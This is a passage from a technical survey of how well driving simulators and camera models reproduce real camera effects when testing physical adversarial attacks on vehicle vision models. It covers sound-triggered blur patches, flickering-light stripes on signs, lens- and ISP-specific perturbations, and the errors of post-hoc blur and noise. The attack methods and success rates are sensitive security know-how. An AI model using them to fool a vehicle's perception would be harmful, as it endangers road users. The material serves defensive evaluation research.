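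Resizing may matter more than compression. *Area is all you need* (2023) found that an adversarial pattern covering a large area withstood image compression but not resizing. The researchers also failed to reproduce some earlier attacks, and they suspect that resizing for the conference proceedings had made the patches they copied from published papers ineffective. A vehicle's software could weaken a pattern in the same way when it shrinks camera frames for the neural network.

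## Can camera effects make an attack succeed that fails in clean frames?

Most of the camera effects described so far remove detail from a pattern, so a clean frame would tend to make an attack look stronger than it is. Some attacks instead rely on a camera effect to complete the pattern, and a simulator without that effect shows a harmless object.

### A patch that needs blur

Some cameras steady the picture with motion sensors that measure how the camera shakes. Sound at a suitable pitch can make such a sensor report motion that is not there. The stabiliser then corrects for the false motion and blurs the image. *TPatch* describes a printed patch that works only in a picture blurred in this way. Its designers optimise the pattern *p* for two cases at once:

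$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{blurred}}(p) + \lambda L_{\text{sharp}}(p)\right]$$

The first term is small when the blurred patch fools the model, and the second is small when the sharp patch leaves the model's answer correct. λ balances the two. As in EOT, the average runs over many images, positions and random changes. Two more terms keep the pattern smooth and make it look like an ordinary picture, such as a cartoon character.

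In simulation, the team inserted patches 48 pixels wide into photographs and added a blur with a strength of 8 pixels. The patch hid an object from three detectors in 88.4% of attempts, made them report an object that was not there in 91.9%, and changed the label given by eight image classifiers in 85.7%. An attempt counted as a success only if the attack worked with the blur and the model was right without it, so tests on clean frames would have missed all of these successes.

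Switching on motion blur would not be enough to reveal these attacks either. With 18 pixels of blur, the patch worked in 54% to 97% of cases when the blur ran in three neighbouring directions, and in none when it ran in the other three directions tested. At 9 pixels it worked in at most 10% of cases, and at 4.5 pixels in none. CARLA's older default settings cap blur at 2.8 pixels in an 800-pixel-wide frame, so tests using them would probably miss this attack even if an experimenter shook the virtual camera.

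The patch also has to stay inactive under the blur of normal driving. The team drove at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and compared the pictures with artificially blurred ones. The radial blur in the real pictures had a strength of about 0.02. At that strength, the patch did not make a detector report a false object in any of 500 images. At a strength of 0.1, which the team equates with 200 to 300 km/h, it did so in 5.2% of images.

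The paper does not relate these strengths to an exposure time. If the strength is the length of the smear divided by the distance from the image centre, it equals *vt/Z*, the distance the car travels during the exposure divided by the distance to the object. A speed of 54 km/h and a 20-millisecond exposure give a strength of 0.02 for an object 15 metres ahead, which fits the measurement. The same speed and exposure would give 0.1 for an object 3 metres ahead, so a strength of 0.1 does not require very high speed. But at that distance, a patch 3 metres to the side would already have left the frame of the forward camera in the earlier worked example.

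For the road tests, the team mounted a phone on the front of a small automated vehicle and drove towards the patch at 5 km/h. They scored each run by its best 150 consecutive frames out of about 300, which is more generous than counting every frame. Against the detectors the team had optimised the patches for, the hiding attack scored 100% and the false-object attack 86.4%. Against other detectors, the scores were 98.3% and 64.2%. The patch set off the attack by accident in about 1% of frames without the sound, at speeds up to 15 km/h.

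In a control with similar sound but no patch, the stop sign went undetected in only 3.3% of frames, so blur alone does not explain the result. The researchers suspect that the hiding patch also helps by covering parts of the sign that detectors rely on. Testing a plain sticker under the same blur would show how much of the effect comes from covering the sign.

A simulator can reproduce this attack only if it models image stabilisation and the image movement that stabilisation adds during the exposure. CARLA computes blur from camera and object movement, so a false sensor reading would not change its frames. The attack affects only cameras with this kind of stabilisation. The road tests used phones in place of a car's camera, so they do not show that production driving cameras are vulnerable. Kühr and colleagues rated two other acoustic attacks as low risk, partly because those attacks worked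 only from less than a metre away. The roadside version of this one reached about 6 metres.

### Light that only a rolling shutter records

Another group of attacks leaves the object unchanged and alters the light on it. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, shone an LED lamp on an object and varied its brightness and colour too fast for a person to notice. Each row of a rolling-shutter image then records a different stretch of the flicker. The brightness of a pixel in row *y* is

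$$I(y) = I_{\text{amb}} + I_{\text{lamp}}\, g(y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t} f(\tau)\,d\tau$$

*I*<sub>amb</sub> is the pixel's value under the surrounding light alone, and *I*<sub>lamp</sub> is what the lamp adds at full power. The function *f* is the lamp's brightness over time, *t* is the exposure time and *t<sub>y</sub>* is when row *y* starts its exposure. The average *g* differs from row to row, which produces coloured stripes. In a CARLA frame every row shows the same instant, so *g* would be the same everywhere and the object would have at most an even tint.

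At an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, the attack made a classifier label a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different angles. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72% of 194 photographs. It stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. Sayles and colleagues had designed the light signal in a simulation that included the camera's row-by-row exposure, and the photographs generally followed the simulated trends. This suggests that a fairly simple model of row-by-row exposure can be enough to reveal the attack, though the target was an ordinary image classifier and the camera was a phone.

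*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* tested the attack on the road with a camera from the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The test car approached a stop sign at about 10 km/h on a partly cloudy day. Random stripes had almost no effect. Stripes that drifted across the sign from frame to frame produced a wrong label in 54.5% of frames, but the label kept changing. When the team held the stripes steady on the sign, the average rose to 81.5%. Another version, which needs a sensor attached to the victim's camera cable, made the classifier choose "priority road" in 83.2% of frames on average and in over 97% in the best run. The detector still found the sign in the right place, so a simulated test that measured only detection would miss the attack, even if it simulated the rolling shutter perfectly.

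Exposure time matters because longer exposures overlap more from one row to the next. If the sensor starts each row *r* seconds after the previous one and exposes it for *t* seconds, rows that are *n* apart share a fraction 1 − *nr/t* of their exposure, or none if this is negative. The Apollo camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, and a stop sign 75 cm high and 20 metres away covers about 150 of its rows. If the pattern has five bands, neighbouring bands are 30 rows apart and their exposures start 0.9 milliseconds apart.

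| Exposure time | Light shared by neighbouring bands | Result of the targeted attack on a 1:10 model road |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2,000 s | 0% | high success at all distances |
| 1/750 s | 33% | high success at all distances |
| 1/500 s | 55% | high success only within the equivalent of 17.5 m |
| 1/250 s | 78% | no success at any distance |

The camera's exposure time therefore determines whether this attack can work. A simulator that modeled a rolling shutter but fixed the exposure at 20 milliseconds would wrongly show the attack failing in daylight. Bright light helps the attacker by shortening the exposure, but it also overpowers the lamp. In the laboratory, the attack became less successful as the surrounding light grew stronger.

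Kühr and colleagues report that many automotive sensors can reduce the flicker of LED lights, often with proprietary algorithms. A simulator that models a plain rolling shutter could therefore overstate how well a rolling-shutter attack works on such a sensor. Kühr and colleagues still rated four of the seven such attacks they reviewed as high risk.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* describes earlier work in which Köhler and colleagues aimed a laser at a camera lens, recorded the resulting stripes in a dark room and laid them over other images. Some stripe patterns made a detector miss up to 75% of objects. In a driving simulator, the attack noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists.

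### Attacks on one processor or one lens

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, described earlier, also tested a version of the attack meant to fool only one of the four processing chains. The optimisation rewards the intended wrong label on the chosen chain and penalises any change in the classifier's output on the others. The perturbations produced the intended label in 92.2% to 98.2% of images on the chosen chain and caused errors in at most 4.8% of images on the others.

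Perturbations aimed at either of the two commercial processors caused no errors on the simplest chain, which only fills in the missing colours and is the closest of the four to a clean frame. The optimisation penalised errors on that chain, so the earlier results without the penalty are more informative. In those results, perturbations aimed at the two processors caused errors on it in 39.7% and 18.7% of images. A simulator with a generic ISP would have missed most of these attacks, even though they were not optimised to avoid errors on the simplest chain.

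The researchers added these perturbations to the raw data, so the experiment does not show that a printed object could produce them. In a test closer to a physical attack, they showed altered images on a monitor and photographed them through two lenses, with the same processor behind both. The attack fooled the classifier about 90% of the time with the lens it targeted and less than 10% with the other. The researchers think the patterns exploit the scales of detail that each lens transmits. A monitor emits its own light and can show finer steps of colour than many printers, so a printed version might do worse.

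Kühr and colleagues list two more attacks of this type. One hides a picture inside a larger image so that it becomes visible only after the ISP shrinks the image. The other uses moiré, the false bands that appear when fine lines in the scene interfere with the sensor's pixel grid.

| Attack | Stage that a simulator has to model |
|---|---|
| Patch triggered by sound | image stabilisation and the blur it adds during the exposure |
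| Flickering light on a sign | start time and length of each row's exposure |
| Perturbation for one processor | that particular ISP, working from raw sensor values |
| Perturbation for one lens | that lens's blur at each scale of detail |
| Picture that appears after shrinking | the same scaling algorithm as in the vehicle |
| Moiré | the sensor's pixel grid and colour filters |

These omissions matter partly because real tests are limited. For safety, the *TPatch* attack tests kept to 15 km/h or less. The paper on traffic-sign stripes says simulation is probably the only safe way to learn whether a misread sign leads to a crash, but it identifies no public driving software that reacted to signs it recognised on the road.

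### Do ordinary patches gain from camera effects?

All these attackers designed their signal or pattern around a camera effect, and the sound-triggered patch was even optimised to fail without one. Their success proves that a clean simulator can miss an attack, but not that a patch designed without camera effects in mind would do better on a real camera than in clean frames. The sound-triggered patch suggests it would not, since a strong blur in the wrong direction did not activate it. If a pattern responds only to the blur it was optimised for, an ordinary patch is unlikely to meet a helpful blur by chance.

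An ordinary patch could still have a higher success rate on a real camera than in clean frames, because the camera degrades the sign as well as the patch. Suppose a detector reports a sign when its confidence is at least 0.5. In a clean frame, its confidence in the bare sign is 0.90. The patch lowers this by 0.30 to 0.60, so the detector still reports the sign. On a real camera at night, blur and noise lower the confidence in the bare sign to 0.75. They also weaken the patch, but it still lowers the confidence by 0.26 to 0.49, so the detector misses the sign.

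Testing a plain patch of the same size distinguishes these two explanations. If a grey square lowers the confidence by 0.10 both in clean frames and under the real camera, the detector still finds the sign at 0.65 under the camera, so the pattern matters even when weakened. If the grey square also hides the sign under the camera, the camera has only made the detector easier to defeat.

An attacker can also use blur without any patch. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) optimised motion blur as an attack and reported success rates between 82.9% and 97.6% in the simulator AirSim. For moderate to long blurs, a deblurring network usually cut the success rate of ordinary motion blur by more than half, but it was less effective against the optimised blur.

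Direct measurements on ordinary patches suggest that blur makes them less effective. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, a mild blur, averaging over only 3 by 3 pixels, sharply reduced the success rate. The researchers blurred only the patch, so the test could not show whether blurring the object makes it easier to hide. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) also found that blurring made a patch less effective against an object detector.

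The earlier tests of exposure, by Schack and colleagues and in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, also found that it either weakened the attack or made little difference. Results from the replicas that Wang and colleagues filmed suggest that motion may have helped the attack against one of three detectors, but that comparison also changed the scale and the scene.

The best evidence that camera effects can help an attack concerns image processing rather than noise, blur or exposure. In the digital test by Wei and colleagues, simulated image signal processor (ISP) settings raised AdvPatch's success rate more than they raised a random pattern's. The pictures had already been through one ISP, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every camera effect weakens an ordinary patch.

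## How well do effects added after rendering reproduce a real camera?

A post-hoc camera model applies blur, noise and similar effects to frames the simulator has already rendered. It is the easiest way to fill the gaps in CARLA's camera, because it works on saved images and needs no access to the engine. But the engine has already applied its exposure control and tone curve to those images, so the model has to add blur and noise after the tone curve, whereas in a real camera they arise before it.

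### Five effects in camera order

Carlson and colleagues built a typical post-hoc model. It applies five functions to a finished image *I*, starting with the innermost:

$$I' = \phi_{\text{colour}}(\phi_{\text{noise}}(\phi_{\text{exposure}}(\phi_{\text{blur}}(\phi_{\text{fringes}}(I)))))$$

The first function imitates the coloured fringes of a lens. It shifts each colour channel slightly and enlarges or shrinks the green one, so that a point at (*x*, *y*) moves to (*sx* + *t<sub>x</sub>*, *sy* + *t<sub>y</sub>*), where *s* differs from 1 only for green. The second imitates focus error by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, using weights from a bell curve of width σ:

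$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

The third changes the exposure. It assumes that a pixel value came from an amount of light *L* through an S-shaped curve, works back to *L*, adds a shift Δ*L* and applies the curve again:

$$I = f(L) = \frac{255}{1+e^{-AL}}, \qquad I' = f\left(f^{-1}(I) + \Delta L\right)$$

The constant *A* sets the contrast. The fourth function adds photon noise, which depends on the pixel's value, and read noise, which does not. It accounts for the colour filter at each pixel and for simple demosaicing. The last function represents white balance and tone correction by shifting all colours in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow.

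The paper notes that the list is incomplete. It has no motion blur, rolling shutter, lens distortion, denoising, sharpening or compression.

### What the gains in accuracy measure

The paper tests the model by training car detectors, not by comparing its output with photographs of the same scene. The training images came from Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset that copies the layout of the real driving dataset KITTI, and from the game Grand Theft Auto (GTA). The team added one altered copy of each image, trained the Faster R-CNN detector on both versions, and measured its average precision for cars (on a 0–100 scale) on 1,480 real KITTI photographs.

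With about 21,000 rendered images, adding the effects raised average precision from 58.25 to 62.52 for Virtual KITTI and from 49.80 to 55.85 for GTA. The team also trained detectors on 2,975 images, using each effect alone and all five together.

| Effect added to 2,975 training images | Gain, Virtual KITTI | Gain, GTA |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured fringes | 6.48 | 2.09 |
| Blur | 5.12 | 2.34 |
| Exposure | 2.77 | 1.12 |
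| Noise | 4.00 | 1.26 |
| Colour shift | 3.99 | 1.78 |
| All five | 7.28 | 4.41 |

The separate gains for Virtual KITTI add up to 22.4 points, but applying all five effects together gained only 7.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from variety in the training images, whichever effect supplies it. The effects also added 2.24 points on KITTI for a detector trained on real photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, which already contain a camera's blur and noise.

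Carlson and colleagues argue that the physical basis of the effects matters, because their model did better than standard methods of varying training images. One of these methods, adding random noise, lowered the Virtual KITTI result by 1.27 points but raised the GTA result by 2.21 points.

Neither explanation requires the altered images to match any particular camera. The team tried increasingly wide ranges of settings and kept those that gave the best detector and realistic-looking pictures. Predicting an attack's success rate, however, requires the blur, noise and exposure of one camera in one scene. A detector can benefit from images that are too blurred or too noisy, but a patch test on the same images would give the wrong success rate. The experiments also included no adversarial patterns.

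### Settings learned from photographs

*Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-picked ranges with settings learned from real images. For each effect, a small neural network turns random numbers into settings such as a blur width. The five functions apply these settings to a rendered image, and the image classifier VGG-16 processes the result and a real photograph. Training adjusts the small networks until the two images have similar statistics in the classifier's first ten layers. These statistics record which visual features occur together but not where, so the photograph can show a different scene.

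The team did this for 10,000 GTA images, once with KITTI and once with Cityscapes as the real dataset. The learned settings made the images brighter and bluer for KITTI and darker for Cityscapes.

| Training images | Average precision on KITTI | Average precision on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GTA | 51.01 | 30.13 |
| With random effects from the hand-picked ranges | 48.94 | 34.89 |
| With learned effects | 52.67 | 35.48 |

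Learning the settings gave the best detector on both datasets, but on KITTI it was less than two points better than using the unaltered images. The hand-picked ranges, which had helped on KITTI in the earlier paper, made detection worse this time. Carlson and colleagues think this is because they had chosen those ranges on daytime images, whereas half of the new images show night scenes. So the same set of camera effects can help with one rendered dataset and hurt with another, even when the real test images come from the same source.

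The learned settings may also describe the cameras inaccurately. The team suspects that the blue shift was stronger for KITTI because its photographs contain more sky. If so, the method attributed the sky's color to the camera, and it would tint a rendered patch blue even though the real camera might not. The learned exposure shift for KITTI was 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which leaves almost no room for automatic exposure to vary between frames.

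The results for blur are inconsistent. According to the text, the blur width did not settle and moved towards zero for both datasets, but the paper lists learned widths of 0.94 for KITTI and 0.72 for Cityscapes. The team concludes that Gaussian blur does not match the blur in the photographs and suggests trying motion blur.

Matching whole images is also a problem for patch tests because the patch can be a tiny part of the frame. The 50-pixel patch in the earlier worked example covers about 0.12% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, so the settings could make the frame as a whole look right while giving the patch the wrong sharpness or brightness.

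### Blurring stored values instead of light

Even with perfectly chosen settings, a post-hoc model makes errors because it applies its effects to the wrong quantities. In the earlier example of fine black and white stripes, the lens mixes them to half the light of white, which sRGB stores as

$$255 \times \left(1.055 \times 0.5^{1/2.4} - 0.055\right) \approx 188$$

Blurring the finished frame instead gives about 128. The error is smaller with real ink and paper. If the paper reflects 80% of the light and the ink 4%, the render stores them as about 231 and 56. A real lens would mix them into a grey of 173, while blurring the finished frame gives 144. The error is negligible for faint patterns, such as stripes with stored values of 120 and 136, where the two methods differ by less than one level.

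Blur added after rendering may thus look accurate on asphalt and painted metal but be wrong on a high-contrast adversarial patch. Brightness and contrast clearly affected attack success in tests by Hingun and colleagues, so an error of about 30 levels could change the result.

If a frame has only the sRGB encoding, the program can simply convert the stored values to linear light, blur them and convert them back. CARLA's frames have also gone through a tone curve with its own slope, toe and shoulder, so the program would have to reverse that curve too, using the exact settings of the run. The result would be imprecise near white, where the curve is almost flat and one of the 256 stored levels can stand for a wide range of light.

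### Clipped highlights

A program cannot undo clipping in a rendered frame. In the earlier example of a sunlit patch, clipping reduced the values for an orange ink from 400% red, 200% green and 50% blue to 100%, 100% and 50%. A real camera that cut its exposure to a quarter would record 100%, 50% and 12.5%, which is orange. Darkening the clipped frame to a quarter of its brightness gives 25%, 25% and 12.5%, a dull yellow.

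Clipping also changes the result of blur. Suppose the white stripes of a sunlit patch reach 400% of the brightest level the camera can record, and the black ones 20%. A real lens that blurs the stripes together mixes them to 210%, so the camera records the whole patch as pure white. A program that blurs an already clipped frame mixes 100% and 20%, even if it works in linear light, and gets 60%, which sRGB stores as 203, a light grey.

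The exposure function in the five-step model has the opposite fault, since it never clips. Its formula amounts to

$$\frac{I'}{255-I'} = e^{A\,\Delta L}\,\frac{I}{255-I}$$

With the Sensor Transfer network's setting of *A* = 0.85 and a shift of 0.93, the function raises a mid-grey of 128 to 176, as doubling the light would. Doubling the light would also clip stored values of 200 and 250 to the maximum of 255, but the function maps them to 227 and 253. A faint pattern in the highlights therefore survives an overexposure that would erase it on a real sensor. Schack and colleagues found that a printed patch stopped working when the camera's image clipped, and this function would probably not reproduce that result.

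### Noise of the wrong size

In a real camera, noise arises on the sensor, before the camera applies the tone curve. Photon noise grows with the amount of light, but the curve then increases differences between dark shades and reduces those between bright ones. A program that adds photon noise to the finished frame treats the stored values as amounts of light and leaves out the curve's effect on the noise.

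The table compares the two for a sensor that collects 2,000 electrons at full white and has a read noise of 3 electrons. It gives the standard deviation of the noise in stored levels, before any denoising.

| Light reaching the pixel | Stored value | Noise from a real sensor | Noise added to the finished frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of white | 63 | 3.4 levels | 2.9 levels |
| 20% of white | 124 | 2.9 levels | 4.0 levels |
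| 80% of white | 231 | 2.6 levels | 5.4 levels |

The real noise is strongest in the dark parts of the picture, while the added noise is strongest in the bright parts. Changing the noise strength cannot correct this, because a strength that is right for a white sign is wrong for a dark car door. With the values in the table, the test would cover faint detail in the light areas of a patch with twice as much noise as a camera would add.

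### One blur for every distance

The Gaussian blur in the five-step model has the same width everywhere in the frame, whereas the blur from real focus error varies with an object's distance. The camera in the earlier worked example, focused at 6 metres, blurs objects at 20 metres by 0.7 pixels and objects at 2 metres by 2 pixels, and leaves objects at 6 metres sharp.

Motion makes the differences larger. With a 20-millisecond exposure at 54 km/h, the patch in that example smears by 4.5 pixels at 20 metres and 18 pixels at 10 metres, while a car travelling ahead at the same speed does not smear. No single blur width fits all three. A width tuned to the patch at 20 metres will make the attack look too strong at 10 metres and the car ahead harder to detect than it should be.

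Gaussian blur also acts equally in all directions. A Gaussian with the same spread as the 4.5-pixel smear (σ = 1.3 pixels) leaves 26% of the contrast of both vertical and horizontal stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Real sideways motion leaves 11% of the contrast of the vertical stripes and all of it for the horizontal ones. Depending on its design, a pattern could therefore do better or worse on the road than in the blurred render.

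A more careful model applied after rendering can vary the blur using each pixel's motion and depth, the latter of which CARLA provides. Some errors remain at the edges of objects. When a nearby object is out of focus, the lens mixes its edge with light from the background just behind it, but the finished frame does not contain the background that the object hides.

### Camera effects inside the attack

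Attackers also use post-hoc effects while optimising a pattern. *Dirty Road Can Attack* applies Gaussian blur to its road patch, and to the gradients that guide the optimisation, to prepare the patch for imperfect autofocus and vehicle movement. The program blurs the patch before projecting it into each camera frame, so the blur covers the same number of centimetres of the patch at every distance. For a camera like the one in the worked example, a blur of 2 pixels in the image would cover 2 centimetres of the patch's width at 20 metres and 1 centimetre at 10 metres.

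The same paper tested five ways of processing the camera frames as a defence, including JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The patches were digitally inserted into frames from real drives. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. Stronger processing weakened the attack but also made the system leave its lane even without a patch. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and at least 24 metres long, so the result may not apply to a sticker on a sign.

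Expectation over transformation (EOT) can also include noise, though random noise and random ISP settings gave attackers little help in the tests described earlier.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, avoided modelling the camera at all. An optimiser needs to know how a small change in the pattern changes the model's output, but nobody can calculate this through a real printer and camera. The method is to print the current version, photograph it and use the photograph to compute the model's error. To work out the next change, the optimiser then pretends that printing and photographing left the picture unaltered. If *x* is the original image, *δ* the perturbation and *d* the distortion, the model receives

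$$(x+\delta) + \left[\,d(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\,\right]$$

The whole expression equals the photograph. Its rate of change with *δ* is 1 because the optimiser treats the part in square brackets as a constant. This works if a pixel that is brighter on the screen is also brighter in the photograph, and it fails if the photograph is misaligned.

The test used six images, a laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and an image classifier that recognised five of the six images without any attack. The perturbation was limited to 4 of 255 brightness levels. An ordinary digital attack fooled the classifier on all six digital images, but the classifier recognised three of them after they were printed and photographed. When the optimisation included photographs, the classifier recognised none of the photographed images but still recognised three of the digital ones. The sample is small, but the results show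 how closely an attack can fit the imaging process used to create it.

A second experiment used CARLA's renderer in place of the printer and camera. The team placed patches in 20 scenes and measured the average precision of a detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians. Average precision was 43.29% with an ordinary picture on the patch. It fell only to 38.73% with a patch that could use any colours but was optimised without CARLA's output, and to 0% when the optimisation included that output.

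This last figure favours the attack, because the same renderer produced the frames for both optimisation and scoring. It shows what an attacker can achieve against CARLA, and Xu and colleagues did not print these patches. Effects added after rendering can create the same problem. If an experimenter trains and scores a patch on frames with Gaussian blur and random noise, the score measures how well the optimisation worked. A camera with directional blur and clipped highlights may give a very different result. A fairer simulated test would use kinds of blur, noise and exposure change that were not used in the optimisation.

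### Patches pasted into real photographs

Another approach avoids rendering the scene. The *REAP* benchmark pastes a digital patch into a real photograph, which already contains the effects of a real lens, sensor and ISP. The patch has only the effects that the program models. For a photograph *X*, a patch *P* and a mask *M* that marks the patch's position, the result is

$$X' = t_g(M)\,t_g(t_l(P)) + (1 - t_g(M))\,X$$

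Here *t<sub>g</sub>* changes the patch's perspective to match the sign, and *t<sub>l</sub>* adjusts its lighting by changing each pixel value *p* to α*p* + β. The program estimates α and β from the sign. If, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values is 0.15 and the 80th is 0.65, then β is 0.15 and α is the difference, 0.50. Black on the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.65.

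This adjustment covers the scene's brightness and contrast, including the effect of the camera's exposure. The patch gets no noise, and no blur apart from a slight softening when the program changes the perspective. In a photograph with motion blur, the patch would look sharp on a smeared sign. A detector might react to fine detail that the camera could not have recorded, so the measured success rate could be too high.

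Hingun and colleagues compared pasted patches with real ones by photographing 11 signs in four scenes with different lighting, with and without a printed patch, and pasting a digital copy into the photographs without one. The corners of the pasted patch were off by 1.13 on average with the perspective change and by 1.72 with simple shifting and scaling. To measure colour error separately from position error, they marked the corners by hand. The best light adjustment left an average pixel error of 0.110, or about 28 of 255 levels, roughly ten times the sensor noise in the table above.

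The measure does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. A pasted patch that is 28 levels too bright everywhere, but has its pattern intact, has an error of 28 levels. The error is the same if the pasted patch keeps fine stripes, 28 levels either side of the average, that the real camera has completely blurred away. The first error might hardly affect a detector, but in the second case the camera might have removed the detail the attack depends on. The team did not report the attack's success rate on the 44 photographed patches, which would have shown how much these errors matter.

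The benchmark does show how misleading a simpler simulation can be. Hingun and colleagues also optimised and tested patches on standard drawings of signs, pasted at random positions and angles into photographs. With patches 10 inches square, the attack succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 73.1% of cases on the drawings and 39.2% on the real signs. Against another detector, YOLOF, it succeeded on 70.8% of the drawings of large diamond-shaped signs but only 4.0% of the corresponding real signs. For small diamonds, the rates were 100% and 89.0%. The gap varied too much for a fixed correction to convert one set of results into the other. Lighting accounts for much of the gap, but the experiment did not measure how much was due to blur or noise.

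### Two checks against a real camera

Two experiments compared an attack's effect in processed digital images with its effect through a real camera. *Dirty Road Can Attack* predicted that its patch would make the system steer 23.4 degrees to the left in one frame. With a printed patch on the 1:12 model road and the system's own camera, the angle was 24.5 degrees, a difference of less than 5%. But the camera stood still, so there was no motion blur to predict. The patch was also entirely grey, and the method corrects for how the target camera records printed shades of grey.

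By contrast, even the closest digital colour match in the lamp experiment by Schack and colleagues (described earlier) greatly overstated the effect of the printed patch, though the lamp produced stronger colours than most road scenes.

Neither experiment used the five-step model, and neither tested a moving camera. The two results are compatible if a correction applied after rendering works when the experimenter has measured the target camera and the pattern is large and simple, but fails when it cannot represent the light and colour. Testing this would require photographs of one printed patch, renders of the same views, and effects set from measurements of the camera rather than from the photographs being predicted.

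## How well do sensor plugins reproduce a real camera?

A sensor plugin is a camera model inside or attached to a simulator that works from the rendered light. Like a real camera, it can blur the image and add noise before the tone curve, which avoids the errors caused by altering a finished frame. Its accuracy depends on the light the renderer supplies and on how well someone has measured the target camera.

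Much of the published work on such models comes from Stanford University, where Brian Wandell, Joyce Farrell and their colleagues began building camera simulation software in 2003. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019) describes their pipeline for driving scenes. A traffic simulator places the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. PBRT, an open-source ray tracer, traces light through the scene and a multi-element lens, and their program ISETCam converts the light reaching the sensor into pixel values. The group calls its driving scenes ISETAuto.

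### The light that a plugin needs

The renderer has to supply linear light values over a very wide range. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) states that light from headlamps and streetlights can be up to 100,000 times as intense as light from nearby dark areas. In an 8-bit sRGB frame, white is at most about 3,300 times as bright as the darkest shade above black, so the frame cannot represent the brightness of both a lamp and an unlit sign.

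The missing range matters because bright lamps spill light over the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues estimate that reflections between two lens surfaces usually carry less than one ten-thousandth of a lamp's intensity. At one ten-thousandth, a reflection falling on a patch 100,000 times dimmer than the lamp would be ten times as bright as the patch. A program that starts from a clipped frame treats the lamp as ordinary white, so it adds almost no flare. The simulation by Liu and colleagues covers flare from the aperture edge, dust and scratches, but leaves out these reflections.

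Ideally, the renderer also keeps wavelengths separate. For example, one orange ink might reflect 20% of the light at 590 nanometres and 80% at 630, while another reflects 50% at both. Under light with equal amounts of both wavelengths, a camera's red pixels record the same value for the two inks. Under a street lamp that emits only at 590 nanometres, the second ink is two and a half times as bright as the first. A renderer that stores a single red value for each ink shows them as identical under both lights, so it would miss a pattern in these inks that a real camera would record under the street lamp.

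To render motion blur, *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025) traces each ray at a random instant within the exposure time and averages the results. Giving each row of pixels its own time window would add a rolling shutter. The random sampling also creates noise. If half of a pixel's rays hit black and half hit white, 64 rays leave an error of about 6% of white, and 3,072 rays reduce it to 0.9%. At that pixel's brightness, a sensor that collects 1,800 electrons at white would add noise of about 1.7% of white. With too few rays, the renderer's noise hides the sensor noise that the plugin is supposed to imitate.

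### From light to pixel values

The first stage is the lens, whose point spread function gives the distribution of light on the sensor from a single point in the scene. Liu and colleagues calculate it as

$$P(x,y,\lambda) = \left|\mathcal{F}\left\{a(x,y,\lambda)\,e^{i\phi(x,y,\lambda)}\right\}\right|^2$$

where *a* describes the shape of the aperture and the dust and scratches on the lens, *φ* describes how the lens departs from a perfect one, and 𝓕 is the Fourier transform. The program spreads the light of the whole scene with this function, one wavelength λ at a time.

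The next stage converts light into electrons. Written for separate wavelengths, the formula that Chen and colleagues use becomes

$$S_c = G\,\frac{C^2}{N^2}\,t\,\sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\,Q_c(\lambda)$$

Here *E* is the incoming light, *C* the width of a pixel, *N* the f-number and *t* the exposure time. *Q<sub>c</sub>* is the share of light that a pixel with colour filter *c* turns into electrons, and *G* is a factor that the experimenter calibrates. Results for one camera do not automatically apply to another, because terms such as pixel width differ between cameras. The Google Pixel 4a phone that the Stanford group used for validation has pixels 1.4 micrometres wide. The 3-micrometre pixels of the driving camera in the earlier worked example collect 4.6 times as many electrons at the same f-number and exposure time, which roughly halves the noise relative to the signal.

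The plugin then keeps only one colour per pixel, according to the filter mosaic, and adds noise. Finally it converts the electrons into a whole number. With the Pixel 4a's values, a pixel that collects *S* electrons with a noise of *n* electrons gets the raw value

$$DV = \min\left(1023,\ \text{round}\left(64 + 0.1707\,(S+n)\right)\right)$$

The sensor assigns black a value of 64. A pixel with 1,800 electrons has a raw value of about 371, which varies by about 7 from frame to frame. Above about 5,600 electrons, the value stays at 1,023 and detail disappears.

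In the dark, this step determines how much of a pattern remains. Liu and colleagues estimate that in large parts of a night scene, pixels 1 to 3 micrometres wide capture only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds at about f/4. If white paper gives 36 electrons and the read noise is 3 electrons, the difference between white and a grey 10% darker is only 0.4 times its noise. In the earlier daylight example, it was 3.1 times. The difference between white and black is still 4.6 times its noise.

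Unless the detector works on raw data, the raw values must first go through an emulation of the target camera's image signal processor. This stage is the hardest to copy because manufacturers usually keep their algorithms secret. A plugin that outputs raw values in the right format could instead send them through the real processor, as *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* did with photographic data.

### What makers publish and what they keep secret

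Even with support from Google, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) had to measure or do without several parts of the Pixel 4a in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*.

| Property of the camera | Where the data came from |
|---|---|
| Pixel size, electron capacity, conversion to raw values | sensor manufacturer |
| Read noise, dark signal, differences between pixels | laboratory measurements |
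| Colour sensitivity | published curves, corrected with photographs of a colour chart |
| Lens | a sealed software model from the vendor |
| Tiny lenses on top of the pixels | unavailable |
| ISP | proprietary, left out |

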